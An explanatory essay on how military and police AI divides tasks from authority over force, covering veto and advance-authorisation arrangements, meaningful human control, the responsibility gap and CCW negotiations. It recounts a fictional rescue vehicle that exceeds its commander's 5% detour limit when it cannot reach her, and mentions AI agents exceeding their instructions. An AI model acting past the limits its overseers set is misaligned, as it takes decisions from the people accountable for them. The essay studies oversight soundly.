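# Functional Autonomy and Authority over Force in Military and Police AI

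## What a system does and who may act on it

Armed forces and police use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch places, recognise vehicles and people, rank possible targets and, in some weapons, carry out an attack. *Functional autonomy* means the tasks a system performs by itself, such as detecting, tracking, classifying, recommending or engaging. *Authority over force* means the recognised right of a person or office to order, permit, refuse or stop the use of force. Engineers determine most of a system's functional autonomy when they build and configure it, while law, orders, contracts and daily practice determine the authority, which can differ between two copies of the same software.

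International debate has concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without an operator's help. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the member states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, call fully autonomous lethal systems an edge case among the military uses of AI, which also include surveillance, logistics and support for commanders' decisions. In these other uses, and in policing, people still have to decide who may act on a system's output, even when the software would not be considered a weapon.

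### One vehicle, four arrangements

Suppose a drone films a road behind a front line. Software combines the images with radar data, a classifier labels one vehicle as a rocket launcher with a score of 0.9 out of 1, and a recommendation to strike appears on a screen. What happens to the vehicle depends on the *supervision arrangement*, meaning who reviews the output, when, with what information, and with what power to refuse or stop what follows.

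An intelligence unit might only collect such sightings. An analyst looks at the image, agrees or disagrees with the label, and files a report, which a targeting staff may or may not read later. No one in the room can order a strike. The software is a decision-support system, which means it informs or recommends but does not itself apply force.

The same software could be connected to a missile battery, with a rule that an operator must approve each strike separately. If the operator leaves the desk for five minutes, the launcher keeps driving but cannot fire.

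With one setting changed, the operator sees the same vehicle and recommendation beside a countdown, and has ten seconds to veto the strike. If the operator leaves the desk this time, the missile destroys the launcher.

A commander can also authorise an attack before the vehicle appears. At six in the morning, she permits attacks on rocket launchers along a marked stretch of road until noon. At 10:40 the classifier labels the vehicle a launcher and the battery fires. This is *advance authorisation*, which is permission for a class of targets, an area and a period, within which the system then acts. The commander decided that launchers on that road could be attacked that morning, but she did not know which one the battery would hit, or exactly when or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes this lack of knowledge as a general feature of weapons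 that select their targets from sensor data.

The camera, the classifier and the recommendation are the same in all of these settings, so if the classifier tends to mistake timber lorries for launchers, it does so equally often in each. The analyst and the approving operator each have a chance to catch the mistake, and the operator with the veto has ten seconds to do so. The commander could only have allowed for it in the morning, by asking how many timber lorries use the road.

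In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) describes five levels of control that are close to these cases. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target before any attack. At the second, a person chooses from the program's list. At the third, a person must approve the program's choice, and at the fourth, a person has limited time to veto it. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement. The approving operator and the vetoing operator fit the third and fourth levels exactly. The morning commander fits less well. Her arrangement falls at the fifth level because Sharkey counts only people who take part in choosing the individual target, and she did not. This placement correctly indicates that nobody looked at this vehicle, but it is misleading about whose decision led to the vehicle's destruction.

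Sharkey's ladder also ranks its rungs by acceptability. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaigning body, published the ladder. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* rejects even the rung with individual approval because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

### The chain of functions

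The work that led to the label is part of a chain of six steps. Sensors collect signals (*sense*). Software merges them into one picture, so that a radar echo and a shape in an image count as the same object (*fuse*). A model assigns the object to a category (*classify*), and a program proposes a response, perhaps with a choice of weapon (*recommend*). A weapon applies force (*engage*). Afterwards, a person or another program checks the result (*assess*).

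Military planners use a similar sequence, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use it to argue that a useful definition should name the functions in which a system is autonomous, since calling a whole vehicle or weapon "autonomous" doesn't identify them. The "find" link alone may include software that gathers data, assesses it or flags objects as hostile, in any combination. They also think it matters where in the chain the software operates, and regard software that tracks a target a person has already identified as much less troubling than software that finds the target and hands the tracking to a person. If an operator recognised the launcher through binoculars and the software only keeps the crosshairs on it, a person has judged what the target is. If the software identified it and the operator does the tracking,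 the operator may follow the vehicle attentively for an hour without ever asking whether it is a launcher.

Engineering psychologists had developed a general version of this idea long before. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high, so the model describes a system by four levels, where earlier schemes used one. They meant the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They started from the observation that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

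They could draw on an older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for the levels. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. In the middle, it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and one level higher it gives the person a limited time to veto. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone. Applied to the launcher, the scheme gives the same high levels for acquisition and analysis in every arrangement, and the profiles differ only in the later stages. In the analyst's unit, the software only proposes a strike. With the approving operator it executes on approval, with the vetoing operator it executes unless someone objects, and under the commander's morning permission it executes without an operator.

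Moving that one late function from person to machine measurably affects the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight-simulator experiment in which twelve professional pilots tracked a course, monitored instruments and dealt with targets. The computer located and identified the target in both automated conditions; in one the pilot controlled weapon release, and in the other the computer released the weapon too. Tracking error was higher in the manual condition than with automation, and the two automated conditions also differed. The sample is small, and tracking was a separate task that the pilots always did by hand, so the result concerns how they divided their attention, not how well they judged targets. Still, it supports the premise of the 2000 model, since keeping "only" the final release changed how the pilots performed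 on another task.

### Why one level of autonomy is too little

A single overall level reduces such a profile to one figure, so a system with excellent sensors that cannot fire may get a similar level to a crude one that can. Miller, in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, calls a framework of levels "simply a convenient parsing" of the many ways people and automation interact. He also lists three conditions, any one of which makes a system count as more automated, so two systems can move up the scale for unrelated reasons. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000, with some concern, that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than he had expected.

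Even the full profile of stages leaves out who the person is and what standing they have. "Executes if the human approves" describes the missile battery equally well whether the human is an officer who may refuse without giving reasons or a contractor instructed to confirm every recommendation. The scales also include only one human, although an army has many. Under NATO's agreed definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, the personnel even form part of the "weapon system", so "the system decided to fire" can refer to a decision made by a lieutenant.

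Researchers often treat function and authority as the same thing. Jungherr and colleagues define the degree of automation as how far decision-making authority shifts from human operators to AI systems. This definition gives the wrong answer for the launcher. When the unit replaces individual approval with the commander's morning permission, the decision passes from the operator to the commander. The software takes on the function of release, but nobody has granted it a right.

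In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six uses of military AI. The uses were lethal or non-lethal, and each involved decision support, a human in the loop, or full autonomy. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The researchers did not ask separately about cases where a commander authorises a class of targets beforehand. The results therefore do not show whether respondents objected to the absence of an operator at the moment of attack or to the absence of any human decision at all.

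Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". Lundgren and Wood point out that philosophers and lawyers use it for free agents who make choices, while engineers use it for machines that carry out tasks without direct supervision. In their view, machines only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a legally relevant sense. That view could be disputed on philosophical grounds, but it is hard to fault as a description of present institutions, since military and police authority belongs to people and offices.

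### The parts of authority

Authority over force has several parts, and different people can hold them. *Ordering* a strike obliges others to carry it out. *Permitting* a strike lets it go ahead when someone or something else has proposed it. *Refusing* a strike prevents it from starting. *Stopping* a strike halts it once it is under way, which requires the right to send an abort command, a working communications link and a weapon that accepts the command. *Answerability* is the duty to explain the decision afterwards and bear its consequences.

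| Arrangement | Who permits force | When | Who can refuse or stop it | If nobody acts on the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst files a report | A commander who may later read it | After the report, in a separate decision | That commander | No strike |
| Operator approves each strike | The operator, within orders | Between the alert and the strike | The operator | No strike |
| Operator has ten seconds to veto | Whoever put the system into this mode | Before the alert | The operator, briefly | Strike |
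| Commander authorises in advance | The commander | Hours before the alert | The commander, if a link and an abort command exist | Strike |

In the row with the ten-second veto, the operator can stop the battery from firing but does not authorise it to fire. That authorisation came earlier, from whoever decided that the battery would fire unless somebody objected. A veto arrangement is therefore a form of advance authorisation that the operator can cancel. An inquiry that questioned only the operator would miss the person who gave the authorisation.

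All of this concerns *formal authority*, which rules and orders assign. *Effective control* means having the information, time, competence and technical means to change what the system does. An operator may have an unrestricted right to refuse but see an image too grainy to reveal any reason for refusing. The demand that people have effective control over force, beyond formal approval, is called meaningful human control, though its exact content is disputed.

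Diplomats agree more about accountability. *Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, records that in March 2026 the coalition welcomed wording in the CCW draft under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The same draft refers to a "chain of human command and control", but that phrase by itself does not specify who in the chain is accountable for the timber lorry: the commander who set the hours, the operator who let the countdown run, or the officer who accepted the classifier into service.

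### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often use three phrases for these arrangements. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot engage until a person acts, as with the approving operator. A human is *on the loop* when the system proceeds unless a watching person intervenes, as with the veto. A human is *out of the loop* when the system engages and no one can intervene, as may happen under the commander's morning permission. US policy uses its own weapon classes, which are defined more precisely and do not match these phrases one to one.

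The phrase "in the loop" does not specify which function a person performs, what they see, how many approvals an hour the job involves, or whether a refusal carries a penalty. A person who chooses a target and a colleague who then presses the release button are both in the loop. Jungherr and colleagues say that a formal place in the loop is not enough, and that the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time, step in, and bear responsibility for the outcome.

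The term "on the loop" applies whether an operator has ten seconds or ten minutes to veto an action, and whether the operator supervises one battery or forty. It also doesn't specify what a battery does when the enemy jams its link to the operator.

"Out of the loop" is perhaps the least informative of the three, because it refers only to the moment of attack. Lundgren and Wood note that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, covers landmines, anti-radiation missiles and missile-interception systems. A person who buries a mine authorises an attack on whoever steps there, for as long as the mine works. The commander at the road authorised attacks on one kind of vehicle for six hours. Both are "out of the loop", though they authorised very different attacks. Lundgren and Wood's own definition uses a more careful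 phrase, "without contemporaneous human input", which allows for earlier input.

The diplomatic texts raise the same question of timing. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported in September that the 128 parties to the CCW had agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. The agreed definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, refers to engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The word "operating" matters for the launcher because the commander certainly uses the battery but may never operate it. According to a UN transcript, Turkey put on record that the references to control in the group's final report do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Under this reading, a state can count advance authorisation as control.

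### The legal tests for force

In war, international humanitarian law sets three tests that apply with or without AI. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. *Precautions* are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains these rules, and its Article 36 also requires states to review the legality of new weapons before using them. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft from the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), repeats the three tests for these weapons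 and also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The classifier's label helps with the first of these tests and hardly at all with the others. A score of 0.9 for "rocket launcher" does not indicate whether a school bus is in the next lane or how much the launcher matters to the battle. Where an operator approves each strike, that operator or a superior can weigh the risk to the bus against the military value of destroying the launcher while both are in view. A commander who authorises strikes in advance has to make that estimate at six in the morning, for every launcher that might use the road before noon and whatever might be driving beside it. She can do this with some confidence on an empty military road but not on a market road, where her main way to keep the estimate reliable is to authorise strikes for a shorter period or a smaller area. The duty to call off an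 attack raises a further difficulty, because someone has to notice when the supposed launcher is a lorry carrying timber.

Some proposals would therefore limit what a commander may authorise. In a working paper of August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). Under this rule, a commander could authorise rocket launchers as a class of target, but not pickup trucks carrying ammunition, which become military objectives only through their use.

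*Rules of engagement* are a force's own orders about when, where, against whom and with which weapons its members may use force. They apply in addition to the law and can be stricter than it, but never looser. They may also reserve decisions for a certain rank, for instance by requiring a general's approval for any strike inside a town, so they are one of the main ways a force assigns authority. Armed forces usually keep the details secret.

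Policing differs from war because the police have no enemy whom they may attack for belonging to a group. If the camera were on a city street and the software flagged a car as stolen, *necessity* would allow officers to use force only where milder means would not work, and only as much as the situation required. *Proportionality* also has a different meaning than in war, since officers weigh the harm they may cause against the present threat or the seriousness of the offence, not against military advantage. International standards allow intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

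An officer also needs grounds that concern the particular person or vehicle. In the United States, a brief investigative stop requires reasonable suspicion based on specific facts, and an arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard. English law uses the term "reasonable grounds for suspicion". An alert may supply part of those grounds, and how much depends on the law and on what the officer knows about the alert's reliability. Police can also get advance permission for an arrest, usually through a warrant, which a judge or magistrate issues for an identified person on evidence about that person. An arrest warrant gives no permission comparable to the commander's permission to attack any launcher on the road until noon. Each step needs its own justification. A correct alert that a car is stolen may justify stopping it, but the officer needs a further reason to point a gun at the driver.

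## Arguments about whether human approval amounts to control

An operator who must approve each strike has formal authority over a missile battery, since it does not fire without that person's consent. Lawyers, officers, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the operator also controls the battery. Part of their disagreement is about what control is for. Some want it to prevent mistakes, while others mainly want a particular person to be accountable for them.

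The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the concerns behind the hearing. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance and one of the five witnesses, told the members that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said that in many situations the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone who supervises several systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before harm occurs.

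This was expert opinion and doesn't establish how often approval fails, but its main point is hard to dispute. Pressing the button records that someone agreed with a recommendation, and people can agree without having checked it.

The commission opened the hearing with a story from Iraq. In 2004, Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, shooting in celebration. A classifier's label of "armed men, firing" would have been correct, but Ellison had a reason not to act on it because he was close enough to see one man's face.

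### What a reviewer adds

Some arithmetic makes the doubt more exact. Suppose software sends a reviewer a stream of recommendations, and a share p of them is wrong. The reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation with probability d, and mistakenly rejects a right one with probability f. Of all recommendations, a share p(1 − d) is wrong and gets through, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is right and gets through. Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives the wrong share among approved recommendations:

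p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong (p = 0.10), and each reviewer rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones (f = 0.05).

| Chance of rejecting a wrong recommendation (d) | Wrong ones approved | Right ones approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 0.30 | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 855 | 10% |

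In the bottom row, d equals f, which means the reviewer refuses wrong and right recommendations at the same rate. The reviewer has full formal authority to refuse and does so fifty times, but the share of wrong recommendations among those approved is the same as in the software's original output.

Refusals alone are therefore weak evidence of control. The reviewer with d = 0.3 refuses 75 recommendations. Someone who refused 75 at random would leave about 10% of the approved recommendations wrong, and someone whose 75 refusals were all of wrong recommendations would reduce that share to 2.7%. An outsider who knows only the refusal rate can't tell these three reviewers apart. To estimate d, someone has to go back to the cases and check which recommendations were wrong. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, asked at the September hearing to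 what extent the Pentagon does this for its thousands of strikes.

The formula also treats d as a fixed number, but it probably varies in real reviewers. A blurred image that misled the classifier may mislead the reviewer too, and d would then be lowest for the mistakes the reviewer is there to catch. "Wrong" also has to cover more than false labels, as the wedding party in Kirkuk shows. Realistic values can come only from experiments.

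Time limits what a reviewer can catch. With a hypothetical workload of 1,000 cases a day, one person working around the clock without a break would have 86 seconds for each case. Over an eight-hour shift, that falls to 29 seconds, and if half the cases arrive during a two-hour attack, the reviewer has 14 seconds for each of those. Giving every case five minutes would take more than ten eight-hour shifts a day.

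Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline*. People still validate the targets, and most detections presumably never lead to a strike. A single reviewer working around the clock would have 50 seconds for each asset, while thirty reviewers on forty-hour weeks would have six minutes, so the quality of the check depends heavily on how many reviewers are assigned. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes a similar pressure where one operator manages several robots at once, although developers stress that humans keep control of lethal targeting. In a submission to the UN, Ukraine warned that excessive reliance on AI could lead to a loss of human control over critical military processes.

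In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for operational commanders and an exemption for time-critical defensive systems. It argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator can become a rubber stamp. A five-second minimum may prevent reflexive approval, but it doesn't reliably ensure judgement. Under the same rule, the invented reviewer could lawfully clear all 1,000 cases in 83 minutes.

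### Formal authority and command responsibility

The United States has long argued that the people around the operator matter more than any fixed standard for the moment of approval. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), which two outside scholars wrote for the law-of-war institute at West Point, sets out the case that US delegates have made in the CCW talks. The delegates argue that a new legal definition is unnecessary because existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions. They also argue that a fixed standard of control could hold back US forces against enemies who follow no such standard. In their view, people remain accountable throughout, because commanders set the limits of the mission, operators monitor and intervene, and lawyers review the weapon before anyone fields it.

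The position is consistent with how older weapons are treated. A gun crew that shells a map reference never sees the target, but the shelling is still under human control. Its legality depends on whether the people who ordered it chose the target properly and took precautions. The US applies the same reasoning to tested software that a commander uses lawfully. On this view, how much live human input is "appropriate" (the word in US policy) varies with the weapon and the setting. A defensive system that shoots down drones may need less than a loitering munition (a missile that circles until it finds a target) used over a city. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the words "human control" in the CCW draft and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

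The main difficulty is the volume of targets. The two scholars think the flexible standard may work in short, narrow engagements, where an operator can stay focused, but they expect oversight to become nominal in a long war with very large numbers of machine-generated targets. The commander would remain formally responsible for approvals that nobody had time to consider. Holding commanders responsible after the event also helps the people in the timber lorry only if the prospect of it makes commanders more careful beforehand.

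In its strict sense, the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine offers little help when a missile battery makes a false classification, because a missile battery cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own orders and state of mind, and a commander who trusted a tested system in good faith may have done nothing criminal.

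Defenders of the flexible standard can answer that testing, legal review, rules of engagement and inquiries after incidents define what it requires in practice, and that a rigid rule could force operators into constant manual control, even against threats too fast for a human to handle manually. This is a fair answer where those institutions work, but the September hearing gave some reason to doubt that they do. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's programme for reducing civilian harm in May 2026 and found that it had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to improper targeting of civilians, and proposed adding that information to the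 Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties.

The scholars propose minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions. A test of these safeguards would have to measure how well operators catch mistakes when they review as many cases as they would in wartime. Accepting such tests means accepting much of what advocates of effective control want, whatever wording the treaty uses.

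Some Americans want Congress to settle the matter because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without a vote. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall, 2026) asked the armed services committees to put human control of lethal decisions into the annual defence act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a bill of July 2026, would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". Its sponsors, however, say that no intentionally lethal strike should happen "without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). A commander who authorises launchers at six in the morning could well meet the bill's standard but would struggle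 to meet the one its sponsors describe.

### Meaningful human control

The ICRC supports meaningful human control, arguing that the law of war applies to people, who must judge each attack in its circumstances and cannot do so if they cannot foresee what the weapon will do. Anews reports that the ICRC has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. After the CCW conference of November 2026, the ICRC again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews. Since 2021 it has also asked for limits on how long, over what area and in what surroundings the permitted weapons may operate, and for supervision that lets people intervene in time. On this view, the commander's control over the battery depends largely on the area and hours she approves at six in the morning, however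 many people watch the screens afterwards.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful control. They drew on a philosophical theory of responsibility, according to which people control what they do if their conduct responds to reasons. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires that its effects lead back to at least one person, in design or in use, who can understand both what the system may do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

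Suppose a school bus stops beside the launcher, creating a strong reason to hold fire. If the classifier has no category for buses and the operator's screen shows only a close-up of the launcher, neither the software nor the operator responds to that reason. The arrangement fails the tracking condition, although a person approves every strike. Now suppose the operator sees the whole road but arrived yesterday, and nobody has explained which vehicles the classifier confuses. This operator is unlikely to satisfy the tracing condition, so investigators would have to look for someone else, perhaps the officer who assigned an untrained person to the desk, and ask whether that officer understood the risk.

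A commander may also satisfy both conditions without an approval button if she has studied the error rate, knows that no civilian traffic uses the road, and expects to answer for the result. She would still be at the fifth level of Sharkey's ladder.

Critics object that the concept is vague and that it wastes the advantages of autonomy. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, identify four elements that recur in existing definitions: trained operators with clear information, the means and time to intervene, predictable and well-tested behaviour, and a framework of accountability throughout the system's life. They define the concept as direct human oversight with the ability to intervene, and call it paradoxical to field autonomous systems only to restrict them in this way. An enemy can also jam the link that intervention depends on.

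The objection applies to the demand for human control when that demand requires an operator at a console. It largely doesn't apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which doesn't require constant intervention, or to the ICRC's limits on area and time, which still hold if the communications link fails. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because engineers can test whether an abort command arrives, but there is no agreed test for whether a system tracks moral reasons.

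Another question is whose reasons should count, since a weapon may reliably follow the intentions of a commander who is willing to kill many civilians for a small advantage. Feldstein said at the hearing that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine operates within that human framework. Mysyshyn added that AI would not correct a targeting rule that treats demographic traits as proof that someone is a lawful target. A supporter can reply that control was never meant to make an attack lawful. The three tests of the law of war still apply, and evidence that commanders had control makes it easier to blame them for breaking the law.

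In March 2026, more than seventy states backed a binding standard of human control in the CCW talks, according to the Lieber Institute. They did so despite disagreement over the definition, and their wording varied. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft's emphasis on the role of humans in the use of force a valuable framework.

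### The responsibility gap

Tracing assumes that a suitable person exists, but Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with learning machines there may be none. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does because that person could know and steer its behavior. A machine that keeps learning in use comes to follow rules that its maker never wrote and its user cannot inspect. If neither could have predicted the harmful act, it seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine.

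In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this to war, arguing that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. The programmers may not be responsible if they warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, because the army then took that risk knowingly. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not determine which target it chose. The weapon cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Finding nobody who could be held responsible, Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong. He compared it to a child soldier, who acts independently but cannot bear an adult's responsibility. The argument requires a machine independent enough that its choices are no longer the commander's, but not independent enough to be responsible for them itself.

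In many current systems, the software supports the decision and a person still approves the strike. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes the concern that agency in these systems spreads across people and software until it is unclear who is responsible. An inquiry into such a strike would find many people who might be responsible, and each could blame the others.

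Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. According to Hepworth and colleagues, a series of human decisions always leads up to the deployment of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. A legal version of this reply relies on foreseeability. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) draw on negligence law, where a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They argue that after published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, unpredictable conduct is itself part of the foreseeable risk, so whoever deploys an agent can't use its unpredictability as an excuse.

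Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), deny that responsibility is the decisive question. They ask whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and hold that some autonomous weapons could do so.

The foreseeability reply seems right as far as it goes, but it concerns civil liability, which mostly decides who pays compensation. It also makes someone responsible for a risk, whereas Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the death itself. A commander who permits strikes knowing that one recommendation in ten is wrong is responsible for accepting that error rate, but it may be that nobody chose to strike the timber lorry. Some readers will think responsibility for the risk is enough, since people accept it for bridges and medicines. Others will still see a gap in responsibility because they think each killing in war needs a person who judged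 that it was justified. On their view, an approval button helps only if the operator really makes that judgement.

### Control by the command as a whole

The operator is the last person to act before a missile is launched, but is in many ways the worst placed to control its use, because other people chose the target classes, set the tolerated civilian harm, drew up the duty roster and fixed the number of cases per shift. Hepworth and colleagues therefore want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They build on mission command, a leadership style with roots in the Prussian army that NATO has adopted as its overarching philosophy. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates work out the method. A machine would likewise operate within the commander's intent, and accountability would rest on the controls and norms of the whole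 unit.

The case for relying on limits that a commander sets before a mission is strongest where live supervision is difficult. Jamming can cut off a remote operator, but it can't erase those limits. Requiring a person to confirm every step also sacrifices the speed for which the army bought the system. Australian military doctrine already separates *command*, which includes responsibility and accountability, from *control*, a narrower authority over part of what subordinates do.

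Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A driverless vehicle offers a commander three routes for carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery, and she picks the one that compromises between speed and concealment. She orders the vehicle to put concealment first, and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to notify her, but the message fails in a radio dead zone, and it takes the detour anyway. She learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle served her wider intention of saving the soldier.

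The same sequence would be alarming if the vehicle carried a missile. The machine exceeded a limit the commander had set while she was out of reach, and she approved the act only after it had begun. She could still have reversed the detour, but an explosion is irreversible. An evacuation also has one beneficiary whose interests are clear, whereas a strike requires someone to weigh the lives of strangers against a military gain. The story illustrates the proposed arrangement but gives no evidence that it would work for targeting.

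The comparison with subordinates is also weak because mission command depends on mutual trust between people who know each other, and the paper's own table marks that principle "No" for machines. It marks the commander's intent and disciplined initiative "Yes and No". A lieutenant ordered to attack launchers on the road will probably understand that the order doesn't cover a launcher parked outside a hospital, but the software will hold fire only if someone has anticipated that situation. Although the paper describes delegating authority to the machine, the commander only gives it a range of permitted actions, much as in advance authorisation.

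They reply that a commander can have confidence in a machine without mutual trust if designers build legal and ethical constraints into it, people train with it extensively, and its behaviour can still be checked. This would meet part of the objection. Accountability at the level of the unit would still be rather weak, because a unit can revise its procedures but a court martial tries individuals. Meaningful human command could work as a standard of control only if it specified which officer answers for the target list, which for the staffing and which for the limits.

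The authors also regard the fear of unsupervised weapons as largely theoretical, and say it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use. The record of the September hearing includes a New York Times article of August 2026 whose headline reports that a drone guided entirely by AI killed three Ukrainians. But guidance is only one function, and the headline doesn't specify who launched the drone or under what orders.

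### Authority built into the system

Orders and training can fail under pressure, so some engineers prefer to build the operator's authority into the software. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) consider "human in the loop" inadequate and list four properties that a system should have instead. They are more concerned that a commercial supplier could set the limits of what an army can do, but the four properties apply regardless of who wrote the software.

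*Contestability* means authorised staff can reject an output without breaking the workflow. At the battery, a refusal should not freeze the screen or force the operator to restart the queue. *Traceability* lets staff see which model, version, data and rules produced the label. An *escalation structure* automatically sends doubtful or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review, so the case of a launcher next to a bus would go to a superior. *Non-self-execution* means no output can trigger force directly. The model produces a structured recommendation, the army's software checks it against the army's rules, and only an authorised person can turn it into an order.

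The design is attractive because it depends less on operators staying cautious at the end of a long shift. An inspector can also test it easily by refusing a recommendation and watching what happens. At the hearing, Mysyshyn similarly demanded tests under realistic time pressure that examine, among other things, whether operators can interrupt a system and whether people can trace its decisions afterwards.

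Human approval can be a rubber stamp even when a system has all four properties. The reviewer with d equal to f could work at a perfectly contestable and traceable console, and the wrong share would still be 10%. Software can make refusal easy, but it cannot stop a superior who wants more strikes from being displeased. Wei and Shu's answer would presumably be escalation, which takes the hardest cases away from the tired reviewer, and logging, which lets an auditor discover the pattern. But if one in ten of the invented 1,000 cases went to a senior officer for ten minutes, escalation would take almost seventeen hours of senior officers' time every day.

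Non-self-execution also has a drawback. As Wei and Shu word it, the condition covers every kinetic action, so it forbids the ten-second veto and the commander's morning permission wherever a model's output releases the weapon. It would also seem to forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile on a model's output, a case that Americans for Responsible Innovation exempts from its five seconds. At the hearing, Joe Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to focus on whether a system relies on statistical inference rather than on its degree of autonomy, because systems that do can produce very different outputs after small changes in the input. A rule against self-execution could apply only to those systems and exempt simpler automation.

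Records can also be inadequate. Chapa warned that complex systems make it difficult to reconstruct how a recommendation came about. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds after an engagement, so the least supervised attacks may also be the hardest to check. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and leave empirical tests to later research, including tests under degraded communications and enemy deception.

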